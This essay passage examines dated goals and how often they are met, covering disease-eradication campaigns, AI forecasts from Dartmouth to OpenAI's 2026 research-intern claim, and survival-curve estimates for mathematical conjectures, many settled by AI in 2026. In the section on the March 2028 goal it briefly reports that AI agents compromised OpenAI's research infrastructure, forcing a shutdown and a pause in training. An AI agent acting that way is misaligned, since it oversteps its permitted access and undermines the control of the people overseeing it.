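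In 2019 WHO moved the target for eradicating Guinea worm from 2020 to 2030. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) reports only ten human cases in 2025. But the six affected countries also found 683 infected animals, 445 of them in Cameroon, and WHO will not certify eradication until animal infections stop too. The 22 human cases in 2015 therefore made the campaign look much closer to its goal than it was. The campaign had planned around the mistaken belief that people were the only important host, as they were for smallpox.

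### The last 1%

| Disease | First official target | Reduction by then | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | End of 1976 | More than 99.9% | Last endemic case in October 1977 |
| Malaria | About eight years per country from 1955 | No reliable global figure | 282 million cases in 2024 |
| Polio | End of 2000 | About 99% | At least 10 wild cases in 2026 |
| Guinea worm | End of 1995 | 96% | 10 human cases and 683 animal infections in 2025 |

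Health programmes tend to reduce cases by a proportion each year, not by a fixed number, so a programme that has cut cases by 99% may still be far from finished. Cutting Guinea worm from 3.5 million cases to 35,000 takes two tenfold reductions, and getting from 35,000 to a single case takes another four and a half. If each tenfold reduction takes equally long, the first 99% takes less than a third of the total time.

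Guinea worm cases fell by 99% in the 17 years to 2003, then fell tenfold three more times in the next 12 years, so the proportional decline was speeding up well into the last 1%. Progress nearly stopped after 2015, and cases took another ten years to fall from 22 to ten. Extrapolating from case numbers alone would not have predicted that stall, which had much more to do with infections in animals.

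The last cases are also in the places that are hardest to reach, because a campaign first clears countries with good roads, working clinics and stable governments, and ends up in war zones and remote border areas. Somalia was the last country with smallpox, and poliovirus persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Finding cases also becomes more expensive. In 2025 national programmes investigated more than a million rumours of Guinea worm and found ten human cases and several hundred infected animals. A planner who extrapolates from the early years will miss these difficulties, as Kahneman's textbook team did when it extrapolated from its easiest chapters.

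Eradicating a disease is also different from reducing it by 99%, because if the disease can still spread, the remaining cases can rebuild the epidemic when people stop controlling it, as happened in Ceylon. The polio initiative estimates that if the world gave up now, the virus would paralyse many thousands of children a year within a decade. A country that has reduced a disease by 99% must therefore keep paying for vaccines, surveillance and emergency campaigns, but those costs largely end once the disease is gone everywhere. This is why the initiative still expects eradication to save $33.1 billion by 2100, compared with controlling polio indefinitely.

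Reducing these diseases helped many people even without eradication. The Carter Center estimates that its campaign has prevented more than 100 million cases of Guinea worm, and the polio initiative estimates that 20 million people can walk who would otherwise have been paralysed. A record of dated goals should show these reductions alongside the missed dates. The Guinea worm campaign, for example, would have met a target of a 95% reduction by the end of 1995.

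None of the four campaigns met its first official target, although the smallpox campaign overran its planned duration by no more than 10%. Counting every later missed date would overstate the evidence, because polio's seven missed dates mostly reflect the same difficulties and are closer to one case than to seven. Veterinary services had more success with rinderpest, a cattle disease. Their target for eradicating it was 2010, and the last known outbreak was in 2001.

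### Donors and missed dates

Supporters of deadlines argue that deadlines attract money an open-ended programme would not get. *Lessons and Benefits* concludes that a special programme, such as the time-limited one for smallpox, has an advantage in attracting resources and public support. The history of smallpox fits this argument. The 1959 resolution set no date and achieved little, while the ten-year programme of 1967 succeeded. But the 1967 programme also had far more money and staff from the beginning, which could have made the difference without a date.

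Donors have continued to fund Guinea worm eradication despite missed target dates. After the 1995 target passed, the Gates Foundation gave $15 million in 2000 and offered much larger matching grants in 2005 and 2008. After the 2009 target passed, three donors pledged $40 million in 2012 to achieve eradication by 2015. One of them, the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, pledged another $20 million in 2015, when eradication was still incomplete. Polio donors have also continued their support. By 2024, more than two decades after the first deadline, they had committed $4.5 billion to the current strategy.

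It is hard to tell how much the dates themselves contributed, because donors could also see case counts falling almost to zero, and few would want to abandon a campaign at that point. Brieger (2011) warns in *How important are target dates?* that unrealistic goals can raise expectations, disappoint people and scare donors away.

Malaria is the main example of this. After the Assembly conceded in 1969 that eradication would take much longer, UNICEF and other agencies moved their money to general health programmes. Severe epidemics followed in India and Turkey in the 1970s. The missed schedule was only one cause. The United States, which had supplied more than 85% of WHO's special malaria fund, had stopped contributing in 1963. An economic crisis and a steep rise in insecticide prices then made matters worse.

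Because people expected malaria to disappear soon, research shrank and countries trained fewer specialists. When the campaign missed its schedule, countries had neither the new tools nor the experienced staff to change their approach. Research revived largely because the US army needed new drugs during the Vietnam War. The polio and Guinea worm campaigns have avoided this problem by continuing their research and revising their methods as well as their target dates.

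WHO's malaria experts have become wary of setting target dates. In 2019, after a three-year review, they concluded that the world would not eradicate malaria in the foreseeable future. They warned against repeating the first campaign, whose failure had "led to a sense of defeat", according to a press account reposted by Aceprensa. Within weeks, a commission of scientists convened by *The Lancet* proposed eradicating malaria by 2050.

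## Dated goals for building artificial intelligence, from 1956 to 2026

The researchers who set the first dates for building artificial intelligence (AI) had only a handful of working programs to base them on, whereas vaccination had already eliminated smallpox from many countries before WHO set a date for eradicating it.

### The Dartmouth proposal

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten people to spend two months of the summer of 1956 at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They listed several problems, including how to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on "one or more" of these problems if it worked together for a summer.

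The Dartmouth proposal set no date for its conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. People often mistakenly cite the proposal as a promise to solve AI in one summer, probably because they confuse the conjecture with what the proposal expected from its two-month study.

*The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) is McCarthy's account of the meeting, written from memory. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, half of what he had requested, but not until December, when most of the people he wanted already had summer plans. Some never came, and most of the others stayed only briefly. The participants did no real joint work and wrote no report. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw presented a program that proved theorems in logic, but they had developed it beforehand. Ideas from the meeting contributed to a program that proved geometry theorems and to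 the programming language Lisp. McCarthy called the direct scientific results "meager" but thought the summer had mattered because it gave the field its name.

The forecast depended on a group working together, which never happened. Because the organisers were responsible for assembling that group, the goal is better scored as missed than as void. However, the goal was modest and had no test for what counted as "significant".

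### Simon and Newell's four predictions

In November 1957 Simon gave a speech in Pittsburgh, written with Newell, that contained four predictions for the next ten years. They published the predictions in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

| Prediction for 1967 | When it came true | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | 1997 | About 30 years |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | Between 1996 and 2026, depending on the test | 29 to 59 years |
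| Critics find considerable aesthetic value in music written by a computer | Disputed, arguably the 1990s | About 30 years |
| Most theories in psychology take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Not by 2026 | At least 59 years |

The chess goal was met when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, which took almost 300% longer than the ten years forecast. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. However, a human had proposed the conjecture, so EQP did not discover the theorem it proved. By 2026, AI systems had proved important new theorems beyond reasonable dispute. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's program EMI for genuine Bach, though the audience was not a panel of critics.

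The psychology prediction is the vaguest, because almost any theory of the mind could be restated as a claim about a program. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticised the speech.

Simon and Newell had little evidence for their predictions and were extrapolating from the easiest part of the work. In extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon warned his audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". His examples included one that could tell the letter O from the letter A and another that played a fair game of checkers.

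Simon never accepted that the predictions had failed. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. His view is defensible as a judgement about what computers would eventually do, but none of the four predictions was clearly right about the date.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

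In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year programme to build a new kind of computer. The Los Angeles Times (1989) described its aim as a machine that could think, talk and respond to voice commands, and compared the planned effort to the Moon landing. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at 54 billion yen, or about $417 million.

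The official aim was narrower. ICOT, the institute that ran the programme, had to build a prototype by the end of the ten years, according to its summary *Aim of the Project*. The prototype would use many processors at once and rely on logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. *Fifth Generation Computer* gives the target speed as 100 million to one billion logical inferences a second, at least 1,000 times as fast as a typical workstation of the time.

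ICOT finished its prototype in 1992. Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who had believed in the approach, judged that the institute had reached its technological goals but had not shown that logic programming was better than the alternatives. He thought this was partly because ICOT had developed its applications in an artificial setting, without people who needed them. A *New York Times* story, reprinted by Watkins in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project had missed many of its ambitious goals and that Japanese companies did not want the technology, because the computer industry had moved in another direction since 1982.

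Bibel (1992) argued in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* that the public had mistaken a long-term vision for the project's final targets. That may be true, but the vision made the project famous and alarmed its American rivals. The engineers met their goal of building a prototype, but nobody built the thinking, talking machine described in the vision.

### Strategic Computing and the Grand Challenge

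The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) responded with its own programme. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) estimated that the first five years would cost $600 million and proposed three military applications: a driverless land vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help command an aircraft carrier's battle group.

Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes a dispute at DARPA over whether to promise dated goals at all. Robert Kahn, who led the agency's computing office, wanted to fund general research and thought it foolish to specify its results in advance. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, insisted on applications with target dates because he doubted Congress would pay for anything less definite. Cooper got the money, so the dates helped fund the research.

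The results were mixed. The plan called for a system that could understand 10,000 spoken words in an office. By 1987 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had one that recognised 1,000 words in real time, with more than 90% accuracy. In March 1988 the pilot's assistant passed a test in a simulated cockpit, although it took three hours to do calculations that a real flight would have required in 30 minutes. The developers had expected this and were counting on faster computers. The Air Force then asked for a flight-ready version within three years, but the project ended unfinished.

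The land vehicle was further from its goal. Time reported that the Pentagon hoped for one that could perform complex manoeuvres at 25 miles an hour by the 1990s, but the prototype confused shadows with logs and got lost at intersections. DARPA had spent more than $1 billion on Strategic Computing by 1993, according to War on the Rocks. *Strategic Computing Initiative* reports that by the late 1980s it was clear the programme would not reach the machine intelligence it had aimed for, but that its work at Carnegie Mellon laid the foundation for many later driverless vehicles.

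In 2000, Congress set another dated goal, that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. To speed up the work, DARPA offered $1 million in March 2004 to the team whose driverless vehicle crossed about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest. No vehicle finished, and the best one covered less than eight miles. DARPA doubled the prize and held the race again in October 2005. Five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's entry, Stanley, won in just under seven hours.

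DARPA's first race, in 2004, was a poor guide to how soon a team would succeed, because the teams already had vehicles and had 19 months to fix what had gone wrong. DARPA had not forecast a winner that year, so the race is better seen as a dated test than as a missed promise. The goal for 2015 was a promise, and the military missed it by a wide margin. Stanley had crossed a desert without traffic or enemies, which was much easier than replacing a crew in combat.

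### Forecasts of human-level AI

In 1960, Simon made a bolder prediction that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes this prediction. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for machines with abilities comparable to a human's. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

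Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) placed human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The 15 that had already failed showed much the same pattern. One explanation is that a date about 20 years away is near enough to make the work seem important, but too distant to embarrass forecasters during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala found less support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before they die, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

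Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's, rests on a misread spreadsheet column, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the forecaster was an expert, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, but the Google DeepMind paper repeated the original finding in 2025.

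When Armstrong sorted the forecasters properly, 27% of predictions by AI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 54% of those by people working specifically on human-level AI. The predictions therefore still cluster in that range, although the groups are small. The sample is also biased towards early dates, since people with exciting forecasts are more likely to publish them. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which kept 65 predictions after removing duplicates and other unsuitable entries, found that public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people.

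Most of the forecasts had not yet come due, and half of the original 95 gave dates of 2030 or later. People who always say "in 20 years" will be wrong most of the time, but a 20-year forecast made in 2010 may still be right.

### The automated research intern

In the 2020s AI began to reach some targets on time or early. In 2021 professional forecasters expected the best model to score 52% on a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2025, but a Google model scored 50% in June 2022. Tesla, however, had no robotaxis on the road in 2020, although Elon Musk had said in 2019 that it would have more than a million.

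The clearest recent case of a dated goal comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI declared the goal met in *Research acceleration* (2026), which defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

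OpenAI supported the claim with data on how its own researchers use AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps.

| What OpenAI reported | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|
| By mid-August, agents worked 3.1 workdays for every human workday | It counts running time, not results |
| The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents | It measures spending |
| Experiments per researcher reached their highest level since January 2025 | The company's computing power also grew |
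| Agents' success rate generally rose between January and July | More than half of successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention |

Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, explains that the 3.1 figure means 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight-hour human day. A researcher can reach that total by running several agents at once, whether or not they produce anything useful. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, was therefore wrong to describe the figure as more than three days of research output for every day of human work.

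The success rates are better evidence, but the figure for human intervention covers tasks of up to eight hours, whereas the definition mentions tasks of a few days. OpenAI called its measurements preliminary and did not expect research to speed up as much as they might suggest.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the internal data. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had presented the intern in 2025 as a system that would significantly accelerate human research. OpenAI's definition is easier to satisfy, because a system could complete well-defined tasks without significantly accelerating research.

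The goal is still best scored as met. OpenAI sells access to its models, so outsiders can try them on similar tasks and would soon expose a wholly false claim. The word "intern" also implies someone who needs supervision. These data do not settle the separate question of how much the system has accelerated research.

### Why recent goals were easier to meet

OpenAI was looking only 11 months ahead, compared with ten years for Simon and Newell, and it could see its own unreleased models and extrapolate from a trend. In March 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the length of software tasks the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR measured length by how long a task takes a skilled person. At that rate, task length would roughly triple in 11 months (2^(11/7) ≈ 3). Falling sequencing costs had similarly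 helped the planners of the Human Genome Project in 1998.

No such trend existed in the 1950s, because researchers had not found a method that kept improving. The pilot's assistant in Strategic Computing relied on expert systems, programs built from rules that people had to write by hand. Nobody knew how to write enough rules for a machine to understand ordinary speech or recognise a shadow, and more money would not have solved that problem. Today's models learn from huge amounts of data, and they have improved fairly steadily as companies have used more computing power to train them. The Dartmouth proposal had played down the importance of computing power, arguing that the main obstacle was people's inability to write the right programs.

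Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which is progress through hard work and money, from insight, which depends on new ideas. They expect grind to be much easier to predict, but only if the forecaster can show that no new insight is needed. AI researchers could not have shown that in 1957. By 2025, they could plausibly reach a goal a year away by extending methods that already worked, which made it closer to an engineering problem. Leading AI companies could also spend more in a month than Strategic Computing spent in a decade.

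But some of the improvement comes from the choice of goals. A company that knows its unpublished results can announce a target it already expects to reach, much as health officials can meet a target by letting an existing trend continue. Meeting such a goal is good evidence that AI has advanced, but much weaker evidence that the company can forecast more distant or different kinds of results.

### The goal for March 2028

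OpenAI's next goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki described this in 2025 as a fully autonomous system that could run its own research projects. Kahn describes a lower standard, a system that would set its own research questions and need less human input. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman said the goal was to have "a true automated AI researcher and define what that means". Unless OpenAI publishes a test beforehand, it will again be able to choose the definition after it knows what it has built.

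The 2028 goal also requires more than the ability to complete longer tasks. In August 2026, people still set OpenAI's research priorities and decided which results to pursue, and very little of its agents' output was high-level planning. The trend in task length is less useful for predicting when a system will be able to choose a good research question, because METR specified the goal of each task.

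OpenAI may also decide to slow down. In July 2026, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. The company says it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that improves itself while remaining aligned, and that it will slow or stop work if the risk becomes unacceptable. If such a pause delayed the automated researcher past March 2028, the goal would count as missed, because OpenAI controls both the date and the pace of its work. But the miss would not be evidence that the technology was out of reach.

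## How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Mathematicians rarely promise to prove something by a given year, but they usually know when a conjecture (a claim that seems true but has no proof) was first stated and when it was settled. These dates help estimate how long discovery problems last, because a proof depends almost entirely on finding the right ideas. In 2010 and 2012, researchers used them to forecast whether one of the most famous problems in computer science would be solved by 2024. In 2026, AI systems settled so many conjectures that rates calculated from earlier decades no longer describe the field.

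### Hazard rates and survival curves

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a problem still open is solved in that year. If it is always 1%, then 99% of problems remain open after one year, about 98% after two and 37% after a century. A graph of the share still open at each age is a survival curve. For a constant hazard rate h, the curve after t years is:

share still open = e^(−h × t)

If problems are solved at a constant rate h per year, their half-life, the time it takes for half of them to be solved, is 0.693/h, or 69 years at 1% a year. The average wait is longer, at 100 years, because a few problems last for centuries. A constant rate also means that a conjecture that has been open for 200 years is as likely to be solved next year as one stated yesterday.

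Estimating the rate from solved problems alone makes it look too high. Suppose a list contains five problems:

| Problem | Years open | Status | Share still open at that age |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Solved | 4/5 = 80% |
| B | 20 | Still open | 80% |
| C | 30 | Solved | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| D | 60 | Solved | 53% × 1/2 = 27% |
| E | 80 | Still open | 27% |

The three solved problems took 10, 30 and 60 years, a median of 30. That median leaves out B and E, which are still open after 20 and 80 years. The last column uses the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Each time a problem is solved, the method multiplies the share still open by the fraction of the remaining problems that stayed open. B counts among the remaining problems when A is solved at 10 years, but not when C is solved at 30, because B has been open for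 only 20. The share still open first falls below half at 60 years, twice the median for the solved problems.

Counting only the solved problems also raises the estimated hazard rate. The five problems have been open for a combined 200 years and three have been solved, a rate of 1.5% a year. The three solved problems were open for a combined 100 years, which gives a rate of 3% a year.

### Three estimates from past conjectures

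The earliest of the three estimates used only solved problems. According to *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012), Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland based it on the waiting times of 18 such problems, for *New Scientist* in December 2010. Arbesman and Courtland put the chance of a solution to the P versus NP problem by 2024 at roughly 50%. The problem was stated precisely in 1971, so their figure suggests a half-life of about 53 years.

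To get a larger sample that included open problems, Hisano and Sornette started with about 160 conjectures listed on Wikipedia and dropped 16 whose dates they could not establish. Mathematicians had settled 60 of the remaining 144 by January 2012, leaving 84 open. A constant solution rate of about 1% a year fitted most of the data.

In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (AI Impacts, 2020), Bergal applied the Kaplan–Meier method to another list of conjectures from Wikipedia. The resulting curve closely matched a constant rate of resolution, with a half-life of 117 years.

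| Estimate | Half-life | Hazard rate | Solved within 4 years | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New Scientist* | 53 years | 1.3% | 5% | 12% | 48% |
| Hisano and Sornette | 69 years | 1.0% | 4% | 10% | 39% |
| AI Impacts | 117 years | 0.6% | 2% | 6% | 26% |

The first row assumes a constant rate, which *New Scientist* did not claim. The other two rows are not independent, because both samples came from Wikipedia. All three imply that a famous open problem had at most about a one in 20 chance of being solved within any given four years. Bergal suggests that the record could serve as a starting estimate for theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that they resemble mathematical ones. That resemblance is disputed for alignment problems.

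### Biases in the record

Famous conjectures are harder than most, because a conjecture is much more likely to get a name or a Wikipedia entry if it stays open for a century than if somebody proves it within two years. Hisano and Sornette found too few conjectures lasting between a few years and a few decades, and the fit improved when they removed those solved in under 20 years. The estimates are therefore too low for ordinary research questions, although they may be about right for a problem that is already famous. Bergal points out that people may also be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody has solved it, which would bias the estimates in the other direction.

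The number of mathematicians also grew. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures rose by about 2% a year, roughly in line with the world's population. Most conjectures on the list are therefore fairly young, and any of these that will take 200 years to solve are not yet among the solved ones. More mathematicians should also solve conjectures faster, unless they spread themselves over more problems. One objection to the original forecast, published in *New Scientist* in 2011, was that it treated centuries of mathematics as one unchanging process, even though later mathematicians were more numerous and had better tools.

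Hisano and Sornette largely agreed with this objection. They tried four types of curve, could not tell which fitted best, and chose the constant rate because it was the simplest. They concluded that the data were too few, and the process too changeable, for a meaningful result.

The hazard rate may also fall with age, since a problem that has gone unsolved for 300 years is probably harder than a new one. Lipton (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, considers a rule for a problem encountered at a random point in its life. Under this rule, the problem has a 75% chance of staying open for at least another third of its present age. A 300-year-old problem would therefore have a 75% chance of lasting another century, compared with 37% under a constant rate of 1% a year.

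Sempere (2023), in *Measure is unceasing*, set out to test a similar rule, Laplace's rule of succession, on 206 conjectures. The rule puts the chance that a conjecture unsolved for n years will be solved in the next year at 1/(n + 2). The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, was then about 163 years old. The rule gave it a 0.6% chance of being solved in the next year and about a 2.4% chance within four years, and it was proved in the fourth year.

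### The forecasts for P versus NP

P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven problems, including this one. Scientific American's *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science* notes that the right kind of solution could break most online security systems.

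Hisano and Sornette put the chance of a solution by 2024 at 41%, compared with *New Scientist*'s 50%. Quanta Magazine reported that the problem was still open in early December 2026. Both forecasts would count as missed if they were dated goals, but they were probabilities, and one failure is weak evidence against either because an event with a 41% or 50% chance often doesn't happen.

The calculation behind the 41% is a bigger concern. Hisano and Sornette do not show their working, and they write that it allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians. But 41% is also the chance that a problem stated in 1971 would be solved within 53 years at a constant 1% a year:

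1 − e^(−0.01 × 53) = 41%

If they got the figure that way, it wrongly includes the 40 or so years that the problem had already been open by January 2012. Only 13 years remained until the end of 2024, and at 1% a year, the chance of a solution in that time is 12%. The *New Scientist* figure may have the same fault. With a half-life of 53 years, the chance of a solution between the end of 2010 and the end of 2024 would have been 17%, not 50%. A forecaster has to count only the years that remain, because the problem is already known to have stayed open through the earlier ones.

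The starting date also matters if the hazard rate depends on age. Lipton notes that the logician Kurt Gödel described the P versus NP problem in a 1956 letter. If the count starts then, the rule about random encounters implied in 2019 a 50% chance of a solution between 2040 and 2208. If it starts in 1971, the range is 2035 to 2163.

### Conjectures settled with AI in 2026

In October 2025, Ernest Ryu used ChatGPT to settle a question about optimisation that had been open for 42 years, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. In 2026, AI systems began to settle much better-known problems, often with little human help. The essayist Alberto Romero gives the ages of several they resolved between May and July.

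| Problem | Stated | Settled in 2026 | Years open | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-distance conjecture | 1946 | May | 80 | False |
| Cycle double cover conjecture | 1970s | July | About 50 | True |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | July | 87 | False |
| Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture | 1990s | July | About 30 | False |
| Maxwell conjecture | 1873 | July | 153 | False |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | October | 24 | True |
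| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November | 167 | True |
| VP versus VNP | Late 1970s | November | About 47 | VP and VNP differ |

The unit-distance conjecture concerned how often the same distance can occur among a given number of points on a plane. Under the Jacobian conjecture, any map between points that passes a certain test can be reversed. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the counterexample found by a model from Anthropic, another AI company. The counterexample is a map that passes the test everywhere but sends three different points to the same place, so it cannot be reversed.

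The Unique Games Conjecture implies that even approximate answers to many optimisation problems are hard to compute. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife had worked towards proving it for as long as he had known her. In November he reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both released proofs settling VP versus VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. The proofs show that calculating the permanent of a table of numbers takes far more arithmetic than calculating its determinant, a similar-looking quantity.

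There is no sign of a speed-up in the ages in the table, whose median of 65 years is close to the 69-year half-life implied by Hisano and Sornette's rate. The change is in the number of problems solved in such a short time. At that rate of 1% a year, producing eight solutions in the seven months from May to November would take about 1,400 open conjectures, and Wikipedia's list had 129 in August 2025. The comparison is rough because the table contains only successes, some of them less famous than the conjectures on Wikipedia's list.

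A fixed list of problems provides a better test. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that a single OpenAI release in October included proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems ranked as most important. At 1% of the list a year, solving that 18% would have taken about 20 years.

Even prediction-market traders underestimated how quickly AI would solve a major conjecture. In April 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, which is based on the Wikipedia list, put the chance of this happening before 2027 at 29%. The Jacobian conjecture, which was on the list, was settled three months later.

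A forecaster can still use hazard rates if they change from year to year, by adding them up:

chance of a solution within n years = 1 − e^−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

Suppose the rate for some problem is 1% in the first year, then 5%, 10% and 20% in the next three. The chance of a solution within four years is 30%, compared with 4% if the rate had stayed at 1%. The later rates cannot be estimated from the past record of conjectures, because they depend on how fast AI improves and whether it can work on the problem.

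### What 372 out of 4,000 measures

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers that solve or make progress on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 it had tried. An unreleased model produced the results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT's Pro service. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

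| Outcome | Problems | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
| Solution of special cases | About 100 | 2.5% |
| Other progress | About 38 | 1.0% |
| Total | 372 | 9.3% |

The table uses Leech and colleagues' percentages for each type of result. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others by 10 October.

The number of attempts is useful to know because AI companies had often published only their successes. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published that August, put the cost of finding ten solutions at roughly $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many attempts failed. The mathematician Terence Tao had earlier told Quanta Magazine that AI models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

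The 9.3% is one model's success rate, with limited effort, on problems that OpenAI chose. A different selection can give a very different rate. In 2025 Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems, and it slightly improved the best known result for 23 of them (34%). An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%. The October model was not necessarily worse, because the problems and the standards of success were different.

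The 9.3% is not a hazard rate either. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, so the full solutions to 5.9% of the problems took less than six weeks. Scaling that up to a year would be a mistake, because the first attempt solves the problems that are easiest for the model, and repeating it with the same model and effort would probably solve fewer.

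The unsolved nine-tenths may also have been within reach. The October release included a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain solutions of an equation, the zeros of the zeta function, all lie on the centre line of a strip. The model ruled out zeros in the outer quarter of the strip, using a different procedure from the one behind most of the results. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only a sliver. Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the whole hypothesis.

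### Why automatic checking matters

Romero argues that AI advanced quickly in mathematics because answers are easy to verify. During training, a program can check a model's answers and reward the correct ones millions of times, without waiting for an experiment or a human opinion.

Checking proofs by program also reduces the time lost to failed attempts. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts. An expert who needs a month to check each attempt would take 83 years to check them all, while a program that needs a minute for each would take 17 hours. In 2025, Ryu had to check ChatGPT's proofs himself. It repeatedly produced incorrect ones, and he spent about 12 hours over three days picking out the correct steps before he had a proof of a simplified version.

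Mathematicians can now use Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, for much of this work. By October, 42% of the problems in OpenAI's release had complete proofs in Lean. When Aaronson wrote about the Unique Games proof, Lean had verified it, but apparently no human understood it yet.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be checked quickly because it was written in Lean. The proof is 17 million lines of code, and *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Human referees could not have checked that in any reasonable time, but *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checking programs by the following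 day.

Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but people must still check that the conclusion is the one they wanted. This usually takes much less work than checking the proof. In the October result on the strip, the proof was 199 pages long, but the statement in Lean was nine lines.

Automatic checking requires somebody to say exactly what would count as a solution. Mathematicians did this for the Riemann hypothesis more than a century ago, though nobody has yet proved it. In a field where researchers disagree about what a solution would look like, AI can still produce many more attempts, but people have to judge them, and the speed at which they can do so may limit progress.

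## What deadlines and stretch goals do to research teams

The cases so far show how often programmes met their dates, but not whether the dates made any difference, because nobody ran the same programmes without deadlines. A deadline might make people work harder, change which problems they choose, or leave them less time to check their results. Psychologists have tested the effect on effort in many short experiments. Evidence on problem choice and checking comes mainly from observing scientists at work. No researcher has randomly assigned deadlines to research programmes that last several years.

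### Hard goals on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

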